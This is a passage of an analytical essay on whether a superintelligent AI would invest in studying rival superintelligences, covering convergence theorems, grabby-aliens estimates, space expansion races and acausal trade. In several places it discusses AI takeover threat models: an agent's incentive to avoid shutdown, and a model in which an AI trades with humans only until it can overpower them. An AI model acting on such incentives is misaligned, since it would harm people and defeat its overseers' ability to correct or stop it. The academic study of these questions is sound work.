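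Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one outcome for certain, its expected utility is that outcome's random score. If it could lead to any of ten outcomes, its expected utility is an average of ten scores, usually a middling one. With three or more acts to choose from, the more predictable act is therefore more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen. The other biases are towards keeping one's present desires, in many decisions, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

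These predictions are weak. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either. Gallow also proves that a random agent with three acts to choose from has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one, however unpromising that act looks to an outsider.

Two of the biases bear on the study of rivals. The bias against leaving things to chance may count against it. Gallow suggests that an agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because it cannot foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. The same might be true of an agent that investigates other superintelligences without knowing what it will find. But the bias towards having more choices later favours studying rivals, because an agent that learns something before deciding can make a separate choice for each thing it might learn.

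To gauge the overall effect, suppose the agent in the defence example can find out for free whether the rival exists before deciding whether to build the defence. There are eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent looks, whether it builds and whether there is a rival. If the agent's scores for these outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, it prefers to look about 54 per cent of the time. If the chance of a rival is only 1 per cent, the figure drops to about 50.2 per cent. Tarsney's method gave two-thirds in both cases because its agents cared only about how many units they ended up with, whereas Gallow's agents may also like or dislike having looked.

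Even 54 per cent may be too high, because random desires of this kind make useless information attractive. Suppose the number of sand grains on Boracay has 100 equally likely values, and the agent can learn the right one before deciding whether to build the defence. If its scores for building and not building vary independently with the number of grains, it will almost certainly want to know the number first. Hardly any real agent would have such desires. In this calculation, the more possible answers a question has, the more likely the agent is to want to know the right one, whether or not the answers matter to a realistic agent.

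Gallow also shows that knowing an agent's goal may not settle whether it wants information. In a case called Pay for Ignorance, an agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. An infallible predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if she foresaw that it would later hand over one, and none otherwise. Before that later choice, the agent can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning what she predicted. If it follows evidential decision theory and decides each step by working out what it will do afterwards, it knows that it would refuse to hand over a paperclip after learning the prediction, so it expects that learning it would leave it with nothing. It pays the 90 to avoid this, then hands over one more and is left with 9. An agent that could stick to a plan would learn the prediction, hand over one paperclip anyway and finish with 99. Both agents have the same final goal and the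 same evidence, but only the first pays to avoid information about another mind.

### Can the direction be known without the size?

Gallow expects defenders of convergence to reply that useful things have only very minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. He objects that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so nobody can say what the drawbacks will be without making assumptions about its desires. This is right about an agent that hates spying or dislikes thinking about aliens, but less convincing about energy. Better technology reduces the energy needed for a given computation whatever the agent wants, and an agent that values energy only as a means will see using less as a benefit. But better technology may also make other uses of energy more productive, so more efficient computing alone does not show that the agent will study rivals.

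Gallow also doubts that it means much to call free abilities useful, since free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. The same objection applies to free information. Tarsney answers that idealised results can still be informative. For example, theorems about infinitely repeated games help to explain real games, which are always finite. This is a fair defence where information is nearly free. A superintelligence that already has telescopes trained on the sky could check their data for signs of other civilisations with little extra effort. But the theorem is a much poorer guide to whether it would simulate thousands of civilisations.

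*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper about humans' power to override an AI, offers another reply. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely. This follows from what the goal requires, so Clark does not need to assume anything about how common different goals are. Gallow's dispute over how to sample random desires therefore does not affect the direction of the incentive to avoid shutdown. However, Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its strength is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

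The same reasoning applies to a rival that could destroy the agent, since such a rival threatens almost any goal that takes time. But an agent can be threatened by a rival without benefiting from information about it. The agent that needs 60 units is under threat, but it will build the defence whether or not the rival exists, so it gains nothing by finding out. Clark's argument supports the view that agents with many different goals would want protection. It supports studying rivals only where the right protection depends on what they are like.

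### From useful to heavily pursued

Thorstad divides the convergence thesis into claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would seek those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would seek them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity.

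The claim about rivals likewise has three parts: knowledge of rivals might help many agents, many agents might try to get it, and they might invest heavily in doing so. The theorems about free information support the first part, but they support the second only where getting the information takes almost no resources. Miller and Turchin's simulation argument depends on the third.

Thorstad doubts that agents will pursue something just because it is useful, mainly because they have several goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that convergence scenarios tend to treat an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer" whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals. A defender can answer that an agent with many goals may still have a single utility function, which gives each goal some weight. Tarsney's results allow for any ranking of final outcomes, including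 one that gives weight to fairness or to other people's welfare. Free information is therefore not harmful to an agent just because it has many goals, but having them does affect how many resources the agent will spend on information, because each additional goal is another possible use for those resources.

This answer does not cover every agent. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so. Clark accepts that his argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, meaning agents that neither rank some pairs of outcomes nor count them as equally good.

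Thorstad's example of the bank robbery he would not commit does less damage to the claim that a superintelligence would study its rivals than to claims that it would seek power. An agent with moral scruples might refuse to rob a bank or disempower humanity because both harm people, but it could search the sky for signs of alien engineering without harming anyone. Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire still applies, however, because even harmless research takes time and resources.

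Thorstad also criticises theorems that count options. Some of these theorems suggest that most agents would avoid being shut down, because a shut-down agent has only one state left. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of count implies that most agents would tend to go there. Defenders of the theorems can accept this, but then people could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is no longer evidence of what the agent will do. The sand-grain calculation has the same fault, because it treats every difference between possible answers as one the agent cares about.

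### Goals that come from training

Both random models leave out how an agent gets its goals. Thorstad says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that does not mean he could easily have ended up with it. Similarly, an AI that can learn values from reasonably well-chosen training will not acquire its goals at random. Tarsney agrees that he has given no reason to think the goals of actual future agents are random or close to random.

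If training tends to produce agents with open-ended goals that reach far into the future, many of them may have a great deal of use for information about other superintelligences, even if such goals are rare among all possible goals. Most will have little use for it if training instead tends to produce agents with modest, short-term tasks.

An AI successfully trained to share its makers' values would still have a reason to study rivals. One commenter on *Our Reality* objected to Miller and Turchin's insistence on a paperclip maximiser, arguing that any new superintelligence would want to know which others it will meet, especially those that seize resources. Some aligned superintelligences would also expand through space, and they would want accurate estimates of what they will meet for the same reason. The commenter concluded that even if our world is a simulation made to study rivals, this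 is little evidence about whether the simulator is aligned. An aligned superintelligence might also have a population to protect, and could care what its rivals want as well as whether they are dangerous. It would then have uses for information about them that a paperclip maximiser lacks, although it would probably accept fewer ways of getting it.

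## Rivals the agent might meet

A rival that can physically reach the agent affects how much the agent should devote to defence, how fast and how far it should expand, and whether it should fight, trade or merge with whoever it meets. Miller and Turchin give two reasons for studying rivals, and both concern rivals of this kind. The first is to decide how much military capacity to build, and the second is to learn others' values before meeting them.

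To decide how much defence it needs, the agent has to forecast how many rivals it will meet, how strong they will be and how many will attack, but it doesn't need to identify any of them. Miller and Turchin add in *Our Reality* that superintelligences created early in the universe's history will occupy more space, so the forecast should give them extra weight. To avoid a war or arrange a trade with a particular rival, the agent needs to know what that rival wants and would accept, and the rival usually needs to know the same about the agent.

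### Several superintelligences on one planet

Competing companies or states might build two or more superintelligences on the same planet at about the same time. These agents would know they will meet. Each could count the other's data centres, measure the power they draw and follow what the other buys and builds. Goals are harder to observe than hardware, since a rival can state one goal and pursue another, but even partial evidence about them would be relevant to choices the agent has to make soon.

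In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model how an agent treats parts of the world that matter to someone else. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and what it can do in each one depends on the resources it sends there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. Each region's final state gets a score, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest total.

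An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives all the region's possible states the same score. It may still act there to collect resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that eventually returns whatever resources it borrows, as a solar panel returns the energy used to make it. They prove that if a cheap lunch in such a region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

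In their toy example, each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every cell, except perhaps one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, it turns cells into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

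In the model, the agent trades with another agent in the region only while trade gains it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a machine would have reason to trade with people while it was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Once it could gain far more by rearranging the region and nobody could stop it, it would do that instead.

To apply this rule, an agent has to know what trade and force would each yield. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that it already does. They acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the agent already has general methods for predicting the outcomes of its actions when those others are present. Their result is therefore not evidence that an agent would study its rivals, but an agent that followed their rule would first need to predict its rival's behaviour.

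Suppose the agent can gain 10 units by trading with a rival. Attacking would gain it 40 units if the rival is weak and lose it 60 if the rival is strong. If both are equally likely, attacking loses 10 units on average, so the agent trades. If it could learn the rival's strength beforehand, it would attack a weak rival and trade with a strong one, gaining 25 units on average. Learning the rival's strength is therefore worth 15 units to the agent, but it also makes war more likely.

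Information can also prevent a war, as Miller and Turchin hope. Suppose two superintelligences have 100 units of resources each, and a war would destroy 80 of the 200 units and leave the rest to the winner. They could instead merge by building a single successor that devotes an agreed share of all 200 units to each side's goals. If both think the odds of victory are even, each expects 60 units from war, so both gain from any merger that gives each side's goals more than 30 per cent. If each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects 108 units from war and refuses any share below 54 per cent, so no merger can satisfy both and they fight. If they had observed each other well enough to agree on the odds, whatever those were, some split would have been better than war for both, assuming that each could trust the other to keep the bargain.

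An agent with an overwhelming lead has less to learn about its rivals. It needs to know that it would win, but knowing what the loser wants is of little use unless its own goal gives weight to those wants. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups of the same species racing to settle the universe. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. A weaker superintelligence that foresaw this would have good reason to seek a deal before the race began.

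An agent has good reason to invest in information about rivals on the same planet, because it is sure to meet them, needs the knowledge soon and can get much of it by observing them. Even an agent with short-term goals might need to know what they will do. But this justifies only close study of a few actual competitors, not a survey of the minds that distant civilisations might build.

### The chance of company in space

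An agent can't assume that it has rivals beyond its home planet. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a star-spanning civilisation could fairly easily launch the settlement of the entire reachable universe. Such a civilisation could have arisen around so many stars that the absence of any visible sign of one is surprising, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord trace the surprise at finding no other civilisations to the use of single estimates for very uncertain quantities. In their example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Letting each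 factor vary over its whole range leaves the galaxy empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few very small factors can make the product tiny.

They then put in ranges meant to reflect current science. By far the least certain quantity is the rate at which life begins, to which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The result was a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the failure to detect anyone raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The lowest figures are based only on the lack of signals from nearby stars, and the highest on the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

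These are estimates of whether anyone else is out there now, and they give no date for a meeting. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate dates and distances on the assumption that some civilisations are "grabby". A grabby civilisation expands in all directions at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls and keeps going until it meets another. The model has three unknowns:

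- **How the chance of a new civilisation grows with time.** If evolution has to get through several very unlikely steps, the chance that a civilisation has appeared by a given date rises as a power of the time elapsed. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
- **How often such civilisations arise overall.** They infer this by treating humanity's date as a typical date for one to appear.
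- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would look enormous in our sky, and astronomers see nothing of the kind. Fast expanders arrive soon after their light does, so most places with a view of them are already inside their territory. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, with expansion at half the speed of light, 1 per cent of the simulated civilisations meet a neighbour within 19 million years, a quarter within about 490 million and three-quarters within 2.2 billion. With expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light and a power of 12, these times fall to about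 6 million, 190 million and 880 million years. The simulations include civilisations that can see a neighbour from the start, so a civilisation that can't see any, like ours, will probably wait longer.

Hanson and colleagues' evidence for grabby civilisations is that humanity seems to have arrived early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear long after today, unless something stops them, as grabby civilisations would by soon filling the universe. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the first part of this reasoning by criticising the idea that life evolves independently of changes in its star. It also proposes that beings like humans are less improbable than the model of unlikely steps suggests. If that is right, civilisations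 may be more common than Hanson and colleagues think, but the power law behind their dates loses much of its support.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the chance of contact also depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should regard themselves as a random draw from all possible observers. This favours hypotheses on which many civilisations are in humanity's position, and it makes future grabby civilisations within our reach almost certain. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should regard themselves as a random draw from the observers who actually exist in some group. If that group consists of civilisations that have not yet begun to expand, there is about an 85 per cent chance that no grabby civilisations lie in our future, although contact becomes likely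 if planets around long-lived stars are sure to be habitable. Hanson and colleagues implicitly used the self-sampling assumption, but the Center on Long-Term Risk could not reproduce their conclusion from it.

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) shows how strongly the self-indication assumption can shift an estimate. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that civilisations can expand at 10 or at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Under the assumption, the slower speed becomes 99.9 per cent likely, because slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilisations at humanity's stage.

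A superintelligence could probably find out whether planets around dim red stars support life, but it may not be able to learn from observation which assumption about observers to use. Its decision theory and goal might determine that choice instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent that decides on behalf of all its copies has the most influence if civilisations like its own are common. Such an agent should act as though it were almost certain to have rivals if it wants the largest possible total of something, but as though it were probably alone if it wants the highest average. A paperclip maximiser that counted paperclips everywhere would presumably want the largest total.

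*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations seem to be rare or absent, but argues that machines could have expanded inconspicuously. A superintelligence that took this argument seriously would have reason to look for rivals nearby before worrying about distant galaxies.

### What a neighbour would change

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much space a rival would take. Olson assumes that two civilisations expand at the same speed, that neither fights, and that whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. In the case Olson studies most closely, the later civilisation starts expanding when it sees the earlier one start. By then the earlier one has been expanding for as long as its light took to arrive. The table applies Olson's equations to a rival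 3 billion light years away.

| Speed of both civilisations, relative to light | Volume the later one gets, compared with having no rival | Time until the frontiers meet |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | About 4 billion years |
| 50% | 35% | About 1.6 billion years |
| 75% | 16% | About 500 million years |
| 90% | 6% | About 170 million years |
| 99% | 0.6% | About 15 million years |

Up to about 75 per cent of the speed of light, faster travel gives the later civilisation more space in absolute terms. Above that speed, the earlier civilisation's head start outweighs the gain. Over a wide range of speeds, the final volume differs by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our own supercluster and one 8 billion light years away. Two rivals can be much worse than one. If they are each 3 billion light years away and at right angles to each other in the sky, then above about 76 per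 cent of the speed of light the later civilisation runs into one of them in every direction.

These losses are enormous, but knowing about them in advance does not necessarily reduce them. Under Olson's rules, the later civilisation expands as fast as it can and stops where the frontiers meet, whether or not it has seen its rival. Knowing about the rival is useful only if the agent can respond in some other way.

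One such option is to wait. Sandberg finds in *Space races* that a civilisation can do well by settling its neighbourhood slowly at first, then using the resources it gains there to travel far at high speed. A civilisation without rivals loses almost nothing by delaying. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that one expanding at half the speed of light would lose about 0.0000019 per cent of its final volume by starting a century later. If it has rivals, they may claim the more distant galaxies while it builds up, so the best time to speed up depends on how far away the rivals are.

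The agent also has to decide how to act where its territory borders a rival's. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a study of deterrence between civilisations, assumes that no defence works every time. It also argues that a civilisation that faces no threat of retaliation has little need to destroy others. If so, the agent would want to know how heavily armed its neighbours are and whether they see it as a threat.

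The gains from trade depend on what the neighbours want. In a toy model by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a civilisation can spend resources on others' projects in return for help with its own. The civilisation finds worthwhile trades in 37 per cent of the space that grabby civilisations control under one setting, and in about 90 per cent under another. We can't tell from astronomy which setting is closer to the truth, because that depends on the rivals' goals. In a companion model of conflict, the civilisations fight over everything and the winner gets only the territory it could have reached alone, so war wastes resources on average.

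If civilisations expand at high speeds, an agent that waits until it sees a rival will have hardly any time to ask what it wants. In Olson's scenario at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a message sent at first sight would take about 95 per cent of the time left before the two frontiers meet to reach the other frontier. At half the speed of light, it would take about two-thirds. The faster civilisations expand, the stronger Miller and Turchin's second reason looks, because the agent would have to settle its policy towards a neighbour before it had an answer.

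### Is a meeting too unlikely to matter?

Miller and Turchin list the rarity of life and the expansion of the universe among the reasons their thesis might be false. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the farthest point anything leaving today could reach, even at the speed of light, at about 16.6 billion light years away. The region within that distance makes up about 4.5 per cent of the observable universe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), light leaving today from most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field will never reach us. Two civilisations setting out now at half the speed of light could meet only if they started less than about 17 billion light years apart. Rivals beyond such limits could matter only to an agent with reasons to care about rivals it will never meet.

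Cosmic expansion strengthens the objection only slightly. In estimates by Sandberg and colleagues, narrowing the search from the observable universe to the Milky Way makes it ten billion times smaller, but raises the chance that we are alone by only 14 percentage points before accounting for the failed searches. Their uncertainty about life is so wide that narrowing the search to 4.5 per cent of the observable universe should change the chance by just a few points.

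The objection therefore depends mainly on how rare civilisations are, which nobody knows. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's results, the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe ranges from under 0.1 per cent to about 95 per cent, depending on the starting assumptions and the treatment of observers. An agent with only today's evidence could not be almost certain of never meeting anyone. A superintelligence might become almost certain by learning how life begins, but it could study that with chemistry and telescopes, without simulating civilisations.

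Suppose it does this and puts the chance of meeting a hostile rival at one in a million. Defenders of the study can reply that a small probability still matters when the stakes are very large. Write p for the probability of a hostile rival, L for the loss it would cause and D for the cost of a defence that prevents the loss, where D is smaller than L. For an agent that values every unit equally, learning for certain whether the rival exists is then worth the smaller of two quantities:

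VOI = min[ p(L − D), (1 − p)D ]

The first quantity applies to an agent that would otherwise go undefended, and the second to one that would otherwise build the defence and could save the resources needed for it if there turned out to be no rival.

Suppose the agent in the defence example owns a thousand galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and that the rival would again take half of the stars and defence would use up 15 per cent. At a probability of one in a million, certainty about the rival is worth 35 million stars. This is only about one part in three million of what the agent owns, but it could support a great deal of research.

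So the study may be worthwhile, but this reply has a limit. If the possible loss grows while the defence takes the same resources, the agent eventually builds the defence without investigating. From then on, knowing whether the rival exists is worth less than the resources the defence takes. Very high stakes are then a reason to build the defence rather than study rivals, unless the right defence depends on what they are like.

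Realistic evidence is also much less useful than certainty. A single detector would have to be wrong less than about once in 430,000 times to raise a one-in-a-million chance to 30 per cent, the level at which the defence becomes worth building. Ten detectors that were each right 80 per cent of the time could do it together if they all sounded the alarm and their errors were independent. The errors of ten simulations that shared one mistaken assumption about how life begins would not be independent.

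The agent could also put off much of the modelling. In the two scenarios from Hanson and colleagues, 99 per cent of civilisations go at least 6 million years without meeting anyone, and after growing for that long, an agent would have far better telescopes and far more computing power. But it can't put off deciding when and how fast to set out, because it may never gain the galaxies that a rival reaches first.

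## Rivals the agent could never meet

Some superintelligences may be so far away that light could never travel between them and the agent. A rival at that distance cannot attack the agent, sell it anything or claim a galaxy it wants, but it can still do things the agent cares about. For example, a paperclip maximiser that values paperclips wherever they exist gains from every paperclip such a rival makes.

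Whether the agent can help bring about those paperclips depends on which decision theory is right. Some theorists think it can, through acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of the other. The agent may also be cut off from a rival because it is unknowingly running as a simulation on the rival's computers.

### A trade without contact

Suppose agent A wants paperclips and agent B wants diamonds, and neither cares where the objects it wants are located. The agents live in regions that will never exchange a signal. A has a stock of carbon that it could burn to power its paperclip factories. If it turns the carbon into diamonds instead, there are 300 more diamonds and 100 fewer paperclips. B has a stock of iron that it can use to make 300 more paperclips if it gives up 100 diamonds. The table shows what each agent gains or loses compared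 with neither helping the other.

| | B makes paperclips for A | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A makes diamonds for B | Both gain 200 | A loses 100, B gains 300 |
| A does not | A gains 300, B loses 100 | No change |

A and B both do better if both help than if neither does. But they cannot agree on terms, and neither can check that the other has kept them or punish it for cheating. A has a reason to help only if its choice is somehow correlated with B's.

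This could happen because the two agents think alike. If they reason the same way about the same problem, A's decision is evidence about B's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis "superrationality", and Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, works out how similar the agents need to be. Suppose that whatever A does, B is 80 per cent likely to do the same. If A helps, it expects 80 per cent of 300 paperclips, minus the 100 it gave up, or 140. If it doesn't help, it expects 20 per cent of 300, or 60. With these payoffs, helping is worthwhile whenever B's probability of helping is more than 33⅓ percentage points higher if A helps than if it doesn't.

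The agents' choices could also be correlated because each predicts the other and cooperates only if it expects the other to cooperate. This could go on forever, since A has to predict B, who is predicting A, and so on. Agents that know each other's source code can sometimes avoid this regress by proving things about each other. For example, each might cooperate if it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate".

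1. If they do both cooperate, the statement is true.
2. Anyone who had a proof that they both cooperate could therefore turn it into a proof of the statement.
3. Given the agents' policy, a proof of the statement makes them both cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if there is a proof that they both cooperate, they both cooperate. This is the statement itself.
5. The agents have now proved the statement.
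6. By their policy, they both cooperate.

Logicians know this result as Payor's lemma. Each agent needs to know a great deal about how the other makes decisions, though neither has to simulate the other.

In either kind of trade, A needs some idea of whether B exists, what B wants, what B could do for A and how B decides. B needs to know the same things about A. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B exists. Helping gains 80 paperclips on average if B exists and loses 100 if it doesn't, so A will not help. If A could first find out whether B exists, and B would make the same check and find A, then A would help only when B exists. A would then gain 40 paperclips on average, so the information is worth 40 paperclips to it.

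### Why the decision theories disagree

That information is worth nothing to a causal decision theorist. Nothing A does can affect B, so making diamonds loses 100 paperclips whatever B has chosen. The same reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that the causal theorist thinks it is too late to change what is in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so would be good news about its contents. It also recommends that A help B if the correlation between their choices is strong enough.

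Functional decision theory, a newer alternative, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places, and recommends the output that would have the best results across all of them. If B runs the same procedure as A, or accurately predicts what A's procedure will do, then A should help. Like evidential decision theory, functional decision theory recommends taking one box, but it ignores correlations that do not depend on the decision procedure. Oesterheld illustrates the difference with a gene that makes people want to chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while gum itself protects against abscesses. A functional decision theorist chews the gum because refusing it would not change their genes, even though a naive evidential view would treat refusal as good news about those genes.

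In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. No experiment could settle the matter, because the theories differ on what would have happened if A had chosen differently. If A helps and B turns out to have helped too, a causal theorist can say that B would have helped anyway.

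Causal decision theory allows some cooperation of this kind. An agent that expects somebody to copy it tomorrow can bind itself today to cooperate with the copies, because today's commitment will cause the copies to be cooperative. The same goes for an agent that expects somebody to scan it and predict its behaviour. But the commitment affects only copies and predictions made after it, so it gives the agent no reason to help a superintelligence that developed independently on the far side of the universe.

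### A universe full of partners

Under Oesterheld's proposal, the agent doesn't need to find one suitable partner beyond the horizon, which would be very hard. Many cosmologists think the universe extends far beyond what anyone can observe, perhaps without limit. If so, it probably contains an enormous number of agents, and some of them will think about cooperation much as the agent does. By promoting goals other than its own, the agent gains evidence that others, including some who can help it, are doing the same.

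The correlation with each agent can be weak because there are so many agents. If the agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more of them to do so. The agent also doesn't need to help the same agents that help it. In the simplest case, where every partner decides exactly alike, Oesterheld finds that an agent should give its own goal no priority over theirs, so it should help others whenever its resources would do more good for their goals in total than for its own.

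Bostrom mentions a similar possibility in a footnote to his paper on convergence. An evidential reasoner might adopt a final goal that is altruistic towards agents like itself elsewhere, because doing so would be evidence that they will do the same. He adds that the reasoner could get the same result by keeping its old goal and acting as if it had the new one.

Oesterheld recommends that each participant pursue a weighted sum of all the participants' goals in its own part of the universe. To do this, an agent needs to know which goals are common, though not what any particular superintelligence wants. It also needs a way to weigh those goals, and there is no agreed scale for comparing different agents. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 does not change that agent's own choices, but it would give the agent 100 times as much weight in the sum.

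Some distant agents are not worth helping, however common they are. Oesterheld describes a species that cares only about its own members, who could not exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here could help them. He also imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new theorems and would find for themselves any theorem an outsider could offer. In another example, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples each have 100 tons of steel. Each ton of steel the queen makes into staples is a ton she can't make into paperclips, so they have nothing to gain by trading. Paperclip maximisers could therefore be poor partners for agents that want the same raw materials, unless one of them has resources that suit the other's goal better, like the carbon and iron in the earlier example.

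How accurately the agent must know others' values depends on how those values are distributed. If they form tight clusters with large gaps between them, a slightly wrong guess may benefit nobody. If they are spread more evenly, a wrong guess will probably benefit some other participant, which is almost as good. To learn the distribution, Oesterheld suggests studying the values of people on Earth and the processes that produce values, such as biological evolution, cultural change and the transition to superintelligent AI. He thinks studying these processes could in principle yield a good map of values across the universe, but would be very difficult in practice.

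The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The idea is not currently one of the centre's research priorities, according to its *Overview* of work on the subject.

### Evidence worth having and evidence worth avoiding

An agent that uses evidential decision theory (EDT) has to estimate how strongly its choices correlate with other agents' choices. Finnveden asks when such an agent would spend resources to improve that estimate in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* He sets aside cases in which the agents can predict one another, so their choices can correlate only because they may reason similarly.

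When two agents are in the same position, evidence about how strongly their choices are correlated can be valuable, as one would expect. Suppose each can pay $1 to send the other $3. Paying makes it either 50 or 10 percentage points more likely that the other pays too, and both agents think the two figures equally likely. An agent that pays without further evidence expects to lose 10 cents, because an average increase of 30 percentage points in the chance of receiving $3 is worth only 90 cents. If the agent could find out which figure was right, it would pay only if it was 50. It would then have an expected gain of 50 cents half the time, so the evidence is worth up to 25 cents.

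The best choice is less obvious when influence runs in only one direction. Suppose that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, but none of this works in reverse. Each of them can again pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice should pay Carol, who can influence her, because this makes it likelier that Bob will pay the person who can influence him, namely Alice. Paying Bob would instead be evidence that Bob will pay Carol, which does Alice no good. If paying Carol makes Bob 50 percentage points likelier to pay Alice, she expects a net gain of 50 cents.

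Now suppose each link is really either complete or absent, with equal probability, and Alice can check any one link for 10 cents. If she checks whether she influences Bob and pays only if she does, she expects 15 cents, because Bob will tend to follow the same policy, and half the time he will find he has no influence over Carol and pay nobody. If Alice instead checks whether Carol influences her, she expects 90 cents, because Bob will tend to check whether Alice influences him and will pay her exactly when her choice made a difference. An evidential reasoner in this position wants to know which agents could influence it, and has little use for knowing which ones it could influence. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and still finds it puzzling.

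Knowing what the other agents will decide would destroy the trade. Oesterheld imagines a game in which 20 people who think alike each choose, by post, between giving every other player $2 and keeping $5. If they all cooperate, each gets $38, and if they all defect, each gets $5. A postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the answers then tells every player what the others will probably do. After that, a player's own choice is hardly any evidence about the others' choices, so they all have reason to keep the $5. Similarly, a superintelligence that modelled distant agents closely enough to predict their decisions would lose its evidential reason to cooperate with them. It would do better to learn what they value and avoid predicting what they will decide.

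An agent can run into the same problem by learning too much about its own position. Two agents that each have an even chance of becoming powerful might both gain from agreeing that the winner will help the loser. But once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to take part. An agent can protect itself by committing to a policy before it learns its position. It can also use an "updateless" decision theory, under which it does whatever it would have committed to before it received the information. Such an agent could study others' decisions in detail and still cooperate.

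### Norms instead of detailed models

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that trades between particular pairs of civilisations are the wrong thing to focus on. Simulating a partner that is simulating you takes a lot of computing, and each deal satisfies only one partner. An agent would do better to produce something that many civilisations value, so that many reward it at once. It could do better still by helping to settle which norms they all follow and refusing to trade with those who break them. Critch calls the result "acausal normalcy".

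Critch's main example is respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering others' territory. Cells have membranes, animals have skin and states have borders, so he expects very different kinds of beings to have boundaries and want others to respect them. An agent could work this out by reasoning about agents in general. He compares the task to moral philosophy, which he thinks people have always used, very approximately, to look for such norms.

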